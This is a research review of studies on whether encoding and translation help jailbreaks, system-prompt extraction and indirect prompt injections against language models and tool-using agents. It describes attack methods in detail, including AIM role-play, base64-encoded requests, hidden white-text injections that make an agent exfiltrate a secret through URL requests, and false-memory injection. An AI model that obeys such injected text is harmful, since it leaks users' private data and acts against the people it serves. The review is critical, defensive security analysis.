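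| Model | Base64 | ROT13 | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9 → 0 | 30 → 4 | 96 → 63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 85 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 → 2 | 17 → 0 | 61 → 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 → 4 | 24 → 26 | 89 → 54 |
| Mistral Small | 21 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 66 → 24 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 17 → 0 | 63 → 13 | 77 → 50 |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 26 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 50 → 29 |

Every model leaked far more when asked for YAML, which leaves text readable, than when asked for base64. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the way the request presents the task. A model that would refuse to reveal its instructions may agree to reformat them, because reformatting looks like routine clerical work. That explanation fits SelfCipher, in which talking about a cipher worked without any encoding. A filter that decodes base64 wouldn't have stopped the most successful requests in this experiment.

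The base64 scores may also be low because the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, failed to recognise some secrets written in base64 and so didn't report them as leaks. Sahu and colleagues compared a random sample of the judge's verdicts with human labels, but they don't say how often the two agreed. The check of each model's abilities doesn't rule out encoding errors either, because a model that could encode a short harmless phrase might still garble a long instruction.

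The rewrite greatly reduced leaks from most models, though less with YAML than with base64. With ROT13, Llama 3 8B's leaks rose from 11 to 12 out of 46. GPT-4.1-mini still leaked more than half of the instructions as YAML, so an operator couldn't rely on the rewrite to protect a password. The experiment also didn't measure whether the stricter instructions made the assistants worse at their ordinary work, which could happen if they reduced leaks by making the assistants refuse harmless requests to reformat text.

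Requiring a refusal at the start is better than assuming one, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the encoding. The researchers discarded every instruction that leaked under direct questioning, so the starting rate was zero by design. Sahu and colleagues found that small changes of wording could alter the results substantially. For example, asking for a "TOML comment" (TOML is another settings format) produced more leaks than asking for TOML. Some of the 46 instructions might therefore have leaked if the plain request had been reworded. Trying several plain requests on the instructions they kept would have shown how many.

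The published numbers are also inconsistent. The text describes a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but the results list one with 119 billion. The rates for Mistral, Phi and Granite don't fit a total of 46 instructions, but they fit totals of 29, 30 and 34. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the large gap between YAML and base64, which appears in all seven models, but they make small differences between the models hard to interpret.

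### From a user's message to a document

In all these experiments the attacker was the user, whose messages a model is meant to follow. None tested an encoded instruction hidden in a document that the model was asked to summarise. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would treat such text as an instruction, which is the third of the four steps an injection has to complete. They don't measure the fourth step, completing an action, because a chatbot without tools has no action to complete.

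In the test closest to an unexplained string in a document, Wei and colleagues sent base64 with no other text. GPT-4 refused 26 of these 32 requests, answered 5 and gave one unclear reply. Claude refused 30. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read base64, gave 32 unclear replies and no refusals. A model has to decode a request at least roughly before it can refuse it because of its topic, so GPT-4 and Claude decoded the base64 without being asked and treated it as a request addressed to them. This agrees with Hartmann's suggestion that models respond by default to whatever a user sends, in any form they can read.

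In preliminary trials, however, Yuan and colleagues found that models tended to translate enciphered text into ordinary language when it came without the explanatory prompt, so they added an order not to translate. A model that only translates an encoded instruction in an email reveals the attack to the user instead of carrying it out. Whether a model obeys, translates or ignores the string may depend on the encoding, the model and the task, and chat experiments vary only the first two.

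Success rates from chat tests may overestimate how often encoded injections would work, because in those tests the user tells the model what the encoding is, sometimes teaches it with worked examples, and often adds role-play. They may also underestimate it, because the requests were for things like weapons and fraud, which developers train models hardest to refuse, whereas an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Only an experiment that puts the encoded text in a document or a tool result can show which error is larger.

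### Tests on newer models

The base64 variants from 2023 are still the cleanest attempt to separate the parts of the attack, but all three models tested are long out of date. A limited search found no repeat of them on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, and no repeat of the hexadecimal comparison.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a smaller base64 test, which used 150 harmful requests and two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. An automatic grader scored each reply for harmfulness, and about 21 per cent of the smaller model's replies and 18 per cent of the larger one's passed a threshold of 0.3. The researchers describe the attack's effect as limited, since a small number of replies accounted for most of the harm. Pruning the models, which means removing some of their internal connections, reduced the shares to 2 and 3 per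 cent.

The same experiment had to exclude Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't decode base64, and ROT13, which none of the models could read. Excluding those cases avoids counting a model's failure to read the text as either safety or success. But the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to the best models now in use.

There is good recent evidence that the stronger models can read base64. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave science questions in base64 to Claude models up to Opus 4.6, and the more capable ones answered with almost no loss of accuracy. A refusal from one of those models is therefore unlikely to mean that it couldn't decode the request, but the accuracy scores don't show how often the models would refuse a harmful request in base64.

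## Does translating an injection make it more effective?

Few experiments have translated an injection, and their results are mixed, with translation lowering the success rate somewhat more often than it raised it. Harmful requests translated into a language like Zulu, however, got past the chatbots of 2023 far more often than the same requests in English. These results are compatible because translation can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request and also less likely to abandon the user's task for an injected one.

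### Low-resource languages and the chatbots of 2023

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent each version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand. The table gives percentages for some of the languages. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the unclear replies.

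| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful, among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 | 76 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 | 49 |
| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 | 47 |
| Bengali | 13 | 81 | 6 | 14 |
| Mandarin | 3 | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's headline figure, 79 per cent, is higher than the rate for any single language. It counts an instruction as a success if at least one of the first four languages in the table produced a harmful answer, so each instruction had four attempts. If those attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 84 per cent of the time at the rates shown. English had only one attempt, so a fairer comparison would have used four English wordings of each instruction.

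GPT-4 gave unclear replies to about two-thirds of the prompts in each of two languages, Hmong and Guarani. Often it named the language or translated the prompt instead of answering, and sometimes it misread a word, for example taking "script" in a request for a hacking script to mean a play. Its clear replies included 150 harmful answers and 24 refusals in Hmong, compared with 83 harmful answers and 95 refusals in Guarani. How well a model reads a language therefore doesn't determine how readily it refuses requests in that language. Yong and colleagues didn't investigate whether the unclear replies came from poor machine translation or from GPT-4's weakness in the languages.

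Yong and colleagues also tried base64, which got a harmful answer to one of the 520 instructions. Wei and colleagues had got 11 out of 32 with their main base64 attack that spring. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against base64 in the meantime, but if it did, the protection didn't extend to Zulu.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took more care over the translations in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, having native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They sent the prompts to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4, first alone and then after AIM, an English role-play jailbreak that users had shared online. They used GPT-4 to rate English translations of the replies, and in a preliminary test its ratings closely matched those of human annotators. The table shows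 the percentage of replies that were unsafe.

| What the user sent | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, other languages | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt alone | 0.63 | 10.19 | 0.95 | 5.96 |
| AIM in English, then the prompt | 72.06 | 80.92 | 28.25 | 40.71 |

ChatGPT's rise from 0.63 to 72.06 per cent comes from adding AIM to English prompts, not from changing the language. The effect of language is the difference between English and the other languages within a row. For ChatGPT that is 9.6 percentage points without AIM and 8.9 with it. For GPT-4 it is 5 points without AIM and about 12 with it.

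Unsafe rates also differed widely between languages. Without AIM, ChatGPT's rate was 4.34 per cent in the three high-resource languages and 14.92 per cent in the three low-resource ones, which included Bengali at 28.25 per cent. Translation quality made little difference when requests were sent without AIM. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rose from 10.19 to 11.15 per cent.

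The most relevant result for injections came when Deng and colleagues translated AIM as well. ChatGPT's unsafe rate outside English dropped from 80.92 to 58.66 per cent, below the 72.06 per cent for an attack entirely in English, and the drop was largest in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT didn't fully understand AIM in those languages. The choice of AIM may also have contributed. They picked it because it had the most votes on a jailbreak-sharing site, where people presumably voted for English wording that worked. A translation can keep the meaning but lose whatever made the wording effective.

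So translating the forbidden request helped the attacker, but translating AIM, the text meant to overcome the model's training, made the attack less effective. An injection is more like AIM than like the request, because it has to get the model to obey.

### What has changed since

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) write in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that safety training still transfers unevenly between languages. But their sources include Deng and colleagues, so the claim rests partly on models from 2023. More recent measurements suggest that simple translation has lost most of its effectiveness as a jailbreak.

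Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They machine-translated prompts from Deng and colleagues' collection and kept the 47 that translated best. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10 per cent of the time, with rates of 17.4 per cent in Zulu and 13.0 per cent in Swahili. English had the lowest rate on every model, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

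The improvement is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski make it look. They compare their Swahili results with a rate of 83.49 per cent that they attribute to Deng and colleagues, but translation alone can't have produced that figure. ChatGPT's rates in the three low-resource languages averaged 14.92 per cent, and its rate in Bengali was 28.25 per cent, so its rate in Swahili can't have been above 16.5 per cent. The 83.49 per cent presumably comes from the tests with AIM. The Zulu results are better evidence of a fall, from 53 per cent on GPT-4 in 2023 to below 10 per cent on GPT-4o, although the two studies used different prompts. The seven models are one or two generations behind the current ones.

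Longer conversations worked much better. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model in English, machine-translated the user's messages and replayed them. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The table gives the percentage of conversations that produced harmful content.

| Language | Machine translation, replayed | Native speakers | Increase in points |
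|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 (original text) | 88.1 | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | 1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | 12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | 12.3 |

In the replayed conversations, every translation did worse than the English original. As with AIM, the originals had been collected because they worked in English.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, because native speakers raised the rates for Zulu and Xhosa. But the English rate also rose, by 15.3 points, with no translation to improve. That increase must come from other differences, probably the freedom to adapt, which the Zulu and Xhosa speakers also had. The Zulu and Xhosa rates rose by less than the English rate, so the experiment provides no evidence that better translation added anything. The samples are also small, with 9 to 26 conversations per model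 in each language and only one Swahili speaker.

Marx and Dunaiski also found a strong correlation between translation quality and success. This finding has the same weakness, since the languages that Google Translate handles badly are probably ones that chatbots read badly.

### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Language made less difference in one recent test of agents misused by their own users. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) used an automated attacker to lead agents through illicit tasks over several turns, and scored how much of each task they completed. Qwen3-Next scored 67.9 per cent in English and between 67.1 and 73.4 per cent in French, Hindi and Telugu. Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0 per cent in English and between 46.3 and 48.7 per cent in the other three languages. Because the requests came from the user, the test did not measure whether agents recognise instructions injected by someone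 else.

The most direct test of translated injections is in a one-page appendix to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The team studied an agent that reads a user's email. One email contains the attacker's text, and the agent's input also includes private information, such as a passport number mentioned earlier in the conversation. The attack succeeds if the model writes a correctly formatted function call that would send that information to the attacker. The attacker didn't know the private details in advance, so one text had to work across many synthetic conversations.

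To test the effect of language, the team started with English attack texts found by TAP, an automated search that proposes texts in ordinary language, tries them on the target and refines them. The attacks aimed to extract a passport number from Gemini 2.0 without added defences. The team translated the texts into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and measured the attack success rate of each version.

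Translation lowered the success rate for 74 per cent of the texts, especially those that had done well in English. Some texts that had done poorly in English improved, with the largest gains in Chinese. Shi and colleagues call this a baseline and say they didn't study other languages systematically. They plot the results but don't report the average change in success rate or say how they checked the translations.

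We would expect this pattern from the way the texts were selected, even if language made no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible wordings of an attack succeed in 50 per cent of conversations and the other half in 10 per cent, in every language. Translating a text amounts to picking a new wording at random. Texts that scored 50 per cent in English will then average 30 per cent in Chinese, and so will texts that scored 10 per cent. Since TAP searches for strong texts, its output should contain more texts that can get worse when translated. Rewording the texts in English would have the same effect.

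The test therefore shows only that an attacker with a good English injection usually has no reason to translate it when the target is undefended Gemini 2.0. It doesn't show how well an attacker could do by running the search in Chinese from the start or by writing the text in Chinese by hand. It also doesn't show what happens when a filter checks the email first, which is where translation ought to help most.

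### Injections in documents that aren't in English

Shi and colleagues' experiment starts from English attacks. Other studies also change the language of the material around the injection, and their results disagree. *MAPS* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents in several languages, found that attacks succeeded more often outside English. Translating the inputs into English first lowered the success rate, most clearly for Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, but the rate stayed above that for the original English. The paper attributes the remaining gap to differences in how models represent and align languages. But translated text is worded differently from an English original, so the translation may cause some of the gap.

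Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, built a detector that flags documents containing prompt injections in English or Bangla (Bengali). They put machine-translated attacks into machine-translated emails, tables, articles and code. The detector combines a small language model with a count of short character sequences. On the test set, its precision (the share of flagged documents that contain an attack) was 0.951 and its recall (the share of attacks that it flags) was 0.892. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.9205.

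That score is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the test texts were attacks. Another detector in the same comparison flagged every text as an attack and still scored 0.8333. The published figures imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of harmless texts, which would be a serious nuisance in an ordinary inbox. Its F1 scores in English and Bangla differed by about 0.05. All the examples came from one set of templates, although the attack categories in the test set differed from those in training.

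The F1 scores measure detection, with no agent involved. In a second experiment, Muhtadi and Tazwar gave the documents to seven language models, each with a single task such as answering a question about an email. They describe no tool calls, so this experiment did not test agents either. When the detector flagged a document, the software added a security warning to the model's instructions but left the attack in place. Other language models judged whether each attack had succeeded. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

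| Model | English, no defence | Bangla, no defence | English, with detector | Bangla, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.1 | 45.0 | 10.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.7 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| BanglaLLaMA-3-8B | 41.1 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 16.1 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| TigerLLM-9B | 30.1 | 19.4 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
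| Average | 31.1 | 26.0 | 21.2 | 20.2 |

Without the detector, Bangla attacks succeeded less often than English ones on four models and more often on three. One of those three, BLOOMZ, completed only 12 per cent of ordinary tasks, so its figures may reflect poor general ability. The detector reduced the average success rate by 10 points in English and 6 in Bangla. On Qwen3.5-9B, the success rates in the two languages were almost equal without the detector, but with it Bangla attacks succeeded three times as often as English ones. The defence therefore widened the gap between languages in this case, which covers one model and one machine-translated set of attacks.

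*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on assistants with long-term memory. A document contains text that makes the assistant save a false memory about the user, which can then influence later conversations. The paper's multilingual test used 200 samples in 20 languages, about ten per language if evenly spread, with the documents translated and the attack text left in English. The test can therefore show whether an English injection still works when the text around it is in Thai, for instance, but not whether an injection in Thai would work.

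It also left little room for the attack's success rate to rise on the most vulnerable models. With English documents, the main attack already got GPT-5.5 to save the false memory in 99.8 per cent of tests involving the user's preferences and beliefs, and in 91.5 per cent of those involving an agent's future actions. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 64.2 and 6.5 per cent, which left more room for an increase.

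Pulipaka and colleagues also had five open models scan documents for planted instructions. Every set of documents used the same 20 attack templates. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, caught every attack in the multilingual set and 99.9 per cent of those in the set about preferences. The weakest caught 67.5 and 70.6 per cent respectively. Foreign-language documents therefore did little to hide the attacks, and an English instruction in the middle of one may even stand out.

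### Why translation can help or hurt

Translation can affect each of the first three steps an injection has to complete. It should mostly help with the first, reaching the model. A filter tuned on English may miss an instruction in Bangla, and some defences depend on how a language is written. Shi and colleagues describe one such defence, spotlighting, which inserts a special marker into untrusted text every eight characters. They found that it works mainly by breaking up the words of the attack. They expect it to do badly on Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can be a whole word, but they don't report testing this.

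At the second step, when the model reads the text, translation can't help the injection if English is the model's best language. The loss in comprehension is probably negligible for French or Chinese on a leading model and serious for Guarani. Machine translation may also add errors. If it turns "forward this message" into "continue this message", the agent won't do what the attacker wanted.

Translation could make the third step, in which the model takes the text as an instruction, either more or less likely. As with encoded text, training to ignore instructions in documents may cover Bangla poorly. But a sudden change of language may make the text look out of place in the document, or prompt the model to translate it for the user, as GPT-4 often did with Hmong and Guarani. Writing the injection in the document's own language would avoid that problem, so an attacker who targets German companies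 has good reason to write in German, whatever the average effect of translation.

Once the model has accepted the instruction, the language should matter less, because the function names and the attacker's address are the same in any language.

### Separating language from translation quality

An attack's success rate can drop after translation because of the new language, translation errors or the loss of wording that someone had selected in English. The easiest way to control for lost wording is to reword each attack in English and test it again. If the success rate drops as much for the reworded attacks as for the Chinese translations, the drop isn't due to Chinese.

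In a stronger design, researchers run the same search for attacks in each language, with the same number of attempts, then translate each set into the other language and test it in both. The following results, for English and Chinese, are invented to illustrate this design.

| Where the attacks came from | Success in English | Success in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Search in English | 50% | 20% |
| Search in Chinese | 30% | 40% |

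In the top row, translating attacks from English into Chinese lowers their success by 30 points. Attacks found in Chinese also get worse when translated into English, by 10 points. Averaged over both sets, success is 40 per cent in English and 30 per cent in Chinese, so the language accounts for 10 points of the drop in the top row. The other 20 come from translation, through both errors and lost wording. A researcher who had only the top row might attribute the whole drop to the model resisting Chinese injections better.

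Researchers can separate the effect of translation errors from that of losing the original wording by having a native speaker and a machine translate the same attacks, then testing both versions without adapting them. Deng and colleagues did this for harmful requests, but the result may not hold for injections, whose exact wording probably matters more. Researchers also need an equivalent of the decoding check for languages. They can send the model harmless instructions in Xhosa, for example, as ordinary user messages and measure how often it carries them out correctly.

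Finally, tests need to vary the language of the injection and the language of the document separately. Shi and colleagues translated the injection, Pulipaka and colleagues translated the document, and Muhtadi and Tazwar translated both, but the three studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success. There is little else to compare them with, apart from a Hindi variant in a study of web-search agents. Testing all four combinations of English and one other language on a single agent would show whether an injection is more effective in the language the model handles best or in the language of the surrounding text.

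## Do encoded injections work on agents that use tools?

Encoded injections probably rarely work on an agent that has to decode the text unaided, but there is little evidence. The most direct test put base64 and binary versions of an injection on a web page for 28 models to read, and both did much worse than plain English. A public competition collected far more injections against agents, but its results combine encodings with other ways of hiding text. Neither includes results for hexadecimal or ROT13. Encoded text may be more dangerous to an agent that can run code, because a very short program can decode it.

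### An injection on a web page

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent with two tools. One searched a fictional company's internal documents, which included a secret about "Project Alpha", and the other fetched the text of web pages. The user asked the agent to summarise a blog post. The post contained part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence and an injection in white text on a white background. The colour hid the injection from people but not from the agent, which received the page as text.

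The injection told the agent to look up the secret and send it to a server that the researchers controlled. The agent had no email or upload tool, but it could send data out with its tool for reading the web, because a request for a web page can carry information in the address. The server logged each request, and an attack counted as successful if the secret arrived. The experiment therefore measured the last of the four steps, a completed action.

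The researchers sent the agent directly to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the page into the search results. They also added no filter, so every injection reached the model, and the model's own training was the only defense.

They used 89 attack templates, several of which were well-known texts circulating since at least 2023. They produced each template in 12 forms, which gave 1,068 attacks, and tried each attack once on every model.

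| Kind of change | Forms | What the model has to do to read it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original English text | Nothing extra |
| Rewriting by a language model | Longer, shorter, reworded, similar in meaning | Nothing extra |
| Translation | Hindi | Read Hindi |
| Encoding | Base64, binary | Decode the whole text |
| Unicode characters | Invisible characters, emoji in place of words | Ignore the extra characters or interpret the symbols |
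| Presentation | Random capital letters, terminal control codes | Ignore the changes |

The design gave the model no information about which encoding was used or how to decode it. The base64 form was therefore much closer to a real encoded injection than the chat tests that included an explanation of a cipher and worked examples.

### Plain English did best

Averaged over all the models, the original text had the highest success rate, followed by the version with terminal control codes, and both rates exceeded 12 per cent. Terminal control codes normally do things like change the colour of text in a command-line window. In this test they came before the injection and did not change its wording, so the second result is mostly further evidence that injections in plain English work.

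Injections succeeded less often in forms that changed the text more. Binary and emoji, which replaced the text almost completely, made the instructions much harder to follow. Base64 also did badly. Rall and colleagues don't discuss the Hindi result separately, so the study adds little to Google DeepMind's finding that translation weakened most injections against Gemini.

Success rates varied far more between models than between forms. Over all 12 forms, xAI's Grok 4 sent the secret in 72.4 per cent of attempts. The next highest rates were 29.1 per cent for Mercury and 28.3 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Six models never sent it. A model's size didn't reliably predict its rate, since Hermes 4 sent the secret in 6.0 per cent of attempts with 70 billion parameters and in 0.1 per cent with 405 billion.

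Going by the published rates, Grok 4 accounts for about a third of all the successes, which makes the averages for individual forms hard to interpret. If base64 had worked every time on Grok 4, a widely used model, and never on any other, its average would have been only 3.6 per cent, and it would have looked much weaker than plain text, which averaged 12 per cent. The study doesn't break down the results for each form by model, so this possibility can't be ruled out. About 773 attacks succeeded on Grok 4. With 89 attacks per form, eight forms could account for at most 712 of these, so at most three of the twelve forms, possibly including base64, can have failed every time on Grok 4.

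### Were the models detecting base64?

Rall and colleagues write that base64 used to work well but now appears to be "reliably detected", even by models with 8 billion parameters. They take this as a sign that defences have improved. Their experiment can't show that, because it recorded only whether the secret arrived at the server.

The secret would not reach the server if the model recognised the base64 as an attack and refused to obey it, skipped the string as meaningless, decoded it wrongly, or decoded it correctly but only described it in the summary. The server log looks the same in all four cases, though only the first should count as detection. A decoding check would have shown which models could read the string, but the paper doesn't report one.

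For binary, the paper's explanation is instead that none of the models could decode it. That may be right, but the evidence for both forms is a low success rate, and nothing in the study's design justifies attributing one to detection and the other to an inability to decode.

Decoding was a serious obstacle in this test because the strings were long. The core instruction alone has more than 300 characters, which become over 400 in base64 and at least 2,400 digits in binary, and any role-play around it adds to that. The model also had to recover the server's address exactly. It could copy the address from the page if the injection was in plain text, but it had to reconstruct it from base64, and a single wrong letter would have sent the secret somewhere else. A model could therefore have understood and obeyed the injection, and the attack would still have counted as a failure.

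The remark about small models is even weaker. The only model listed at 8 billion parameters in the results is Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which sent the secret in about 3 of 1,068 attempts (0.3 per cent). It hardly ever obeyed the injection in any form, so its resistance to the base64 version is not evidence that it detected the encoding. The *Base64Bench* results also suggest that a model of that size may be unable to read base64.

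The claim that defences have improved also depends on the earlier result used for comparison. As evidence that base64 used to work, Rall and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by B. R. Y. Huang on jailbreaks, which are sent by the user. A lower rate in the new experiment could simply mean that models are less likely to follow a string on a web page than a message from the user.

The study offers some evidence against the idea that encoding gets around a model's resistance to injections. If training to ignore instructions in documents covered only ordinary text, some models that resisted the plain version should have obeyed the base64 version. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most useful case because it could probably read at least some of the base64, which *Base64Bench* found it handled fairly well. It never sent the secret in any of the 12 forms, so it resisted all 89 base64 attacks and all 89 in plain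 English. Base64 therefore gave the attacker no measurable advantage, though the model may not have tried to decode the strings, since its task was to summarise an article.

The OpenAI models in the test sent the secret in at most 1.2 per cent of attempts. Rall and colleagues attribute this to training on an instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank instructions from the developer and the user above text from tools. This plausibly explains the low rates in plain English. The study doesn't establish whether the models decoded any of the encoded text, so it is unclear whether the training covers encoded text too.

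### How much 89 failures can rule out

The base64 attack failed all 89 times against each of six models, but an attack with a low success rate will often have no successes in a sample of that size. If the attack worked 3 per cent of the time, the chance of 89 failures would be 0.97 to the power of 89, or about 7 per cent. If it worked 1 per cent of the time, the chance would be about 41 per cent. The usual statistical test rules out a success rate if it would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time, which here excludes only rates above about 3.3 per cent.

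This calculation treats the 89 attempts as independent, but they weren't entirely independent. All had the same goal and ended at the same server, so a model that could not reconstruct the address in one attempt might well fail in the others for the same reason. Different instructions, particularly shorter ones with no address to reconstruct, might have done better.

A rate of 3 per cent would matter to an attacker who can place the same text where thousands of agents will read it. Plain text itself succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time on many of the models, so for these models the experiment can't show whether base64 is useless or about as effective as plain English.

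Each attack was tried only once, which adds to the uncertainty because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Rall and colleagues point out that an attacker who tries repeatedly would probably succeed more often. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the small models that Tailor and colleagues tested in 2026 recovered nearly every base64 message when given the rule. If poor decoding protected some agents in the earlier test, their successors may have lost that protection.

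### The competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI developers and government institutes. The prize pool was 40,000 dollars. The results cover 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against agents based on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

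The agents worked in simulated settings. Some called tools for tasks such as shopping or managing email, some edited software, and some operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Participants wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent was reading, such as a product review or a comment in a file. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The second condition could count against encoded text in particular, because an attack would usually fail if the agent obeyed a base64 instruction but mentioned decoding it.

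The participants knew more than a real attacker normally would, because they could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also include practice runs. Participants could test an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and unsubmitted attempts counted as failures. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8 per cent succeeded.

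To compare strategies, Dziemian and colleagues used language models to describe the attacks and group the descriptions, then settled on 27 labels by hand. The table compares one of these, "Encode or Obfuscate Text", with some of the others.

| Label | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chain of thought (text imitating the model's own reasoning) | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake syntax and delimiters | 56,603 | 4.0% |
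| Encode or obfuscate text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| All attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Multilingual text | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Emotional manipulation | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Encoding and obfuscation ranked sixteenth out of 27, close to the average. The published rate implies about 840 successes with the label, leaving roughly 7,800 among the 246,759 attempts without it, which is also 3.2 per cent. Attempts with encoded or obfuscated text were therefore about as successful as those without.

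The 3.4 per cent success rate covers more than base64, because the label also includes invisible characters, page formatting that hides text, and other ways to keep an instruction from casual view. The example in the paper uses invisible Unicode characters. A model has to decode base64, but text hidden by page formatting can reach it as ordinary English. If most of the 24,829 attempts used hidden English, base64 could have failed almost every time and the overall rate could still be 3.4 per cent.

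Attempts also had about four labels each. If an attacker encoded an instruction, surrounded it with fake system messages and claimed it was urgent, a success would have counted towards all three labels. The 3.4 per cent figure therefore covers attacks that included some form of hiding, even if something else made them work.

Differences between the models could easily account for the gap between 3.4 and 4.3 per cent. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times that for Claude Opus 4.5. If two strategies were equally good, but participants directed an extra 11 per cent of one strategy's attempts at Gemini instead of Claude, that strategy's rate would be about 0.9 points higher. Participants' skill also matters, since the 50 most active accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity.

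Encoding was also less useful in this competition than it would be in practice. The organisers asked developers to turn off their separate filters, and the judges looked for signs of the attack in the agent's behaviour and reply, not in the injected text. Hiding an instruction from a filter or a human reader therefore gave participants no advantage. Encoding could help only if the model itself was more likely to follow an instruction when it was encoded.

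The multilingual label has a lower rate, but it covers only about 29 successes. It includes attacks that switch language partway through. In the paper's example, the Japanese part conceals the attack by asking the agent not to comment on what it has done. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about injections written entirely in another language.

The two studies also produced different results for Grok 4. It was by far the most vulnerable model in the web-search test, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models, it was among the more resistant, along with the GPT models and behind only the Claude family. The tests differed in their attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so a model's rate in one is a poor predictor of its rate in the other. The reruns also confirmed that a single attempt is unreliable, since attacks that had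 succeeded against a model once didn't always succeed against it again.

### When the agent can run a decoder

Rall and colleagues' agent could search documents and fetch web pages, but it couldn't run code. Their conclusion that binary encoding is ineffective in practice applies only to agents that can't run code, because an agent with a command line can easily decode long strings.

A tool changes the second step in the chain, decoding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can decode 5 per cent of binary strings unaided and runs a decoder on 20 per cent of the rest. The decoder adds 19 percentage points, bringing the total to 24 per cent, so the total depends mostly on how often the model runs the decoder. Tests of how well a model decodes without tools could therefore badly underestimate how many injections an agent with a decoder will read.

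The agent still needs a reason to run the decoder, and an agent summarising a blog post may ignore a block of base64. The success rate of encoded injections could therefore depend more on the agent's task than the success rate of plain-text injections does, because the agent reads plain text whatever its task.

Once an injection is decoded, the model receives it in plain text as the output of a tool. The attack then resembles an ordinary injection, so how often the model follows plain-English injections becomes the better guide to whether it will succeed. The rate might be lower than usual because a concealed instruction is a warning sign, or higher if the model treats the output of a command it chose to run as more reliable. Neither the web-search study nor the competition separates these cases.

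Recent reports show that an assistant can decode an injection itself. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Adversa got Grok to decrypt and follow instructions concealed in material it was summarising, and to leak the user's personal data. According to *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026), the instructions stay concealed until they are decrypted inside a trusted execution environment.

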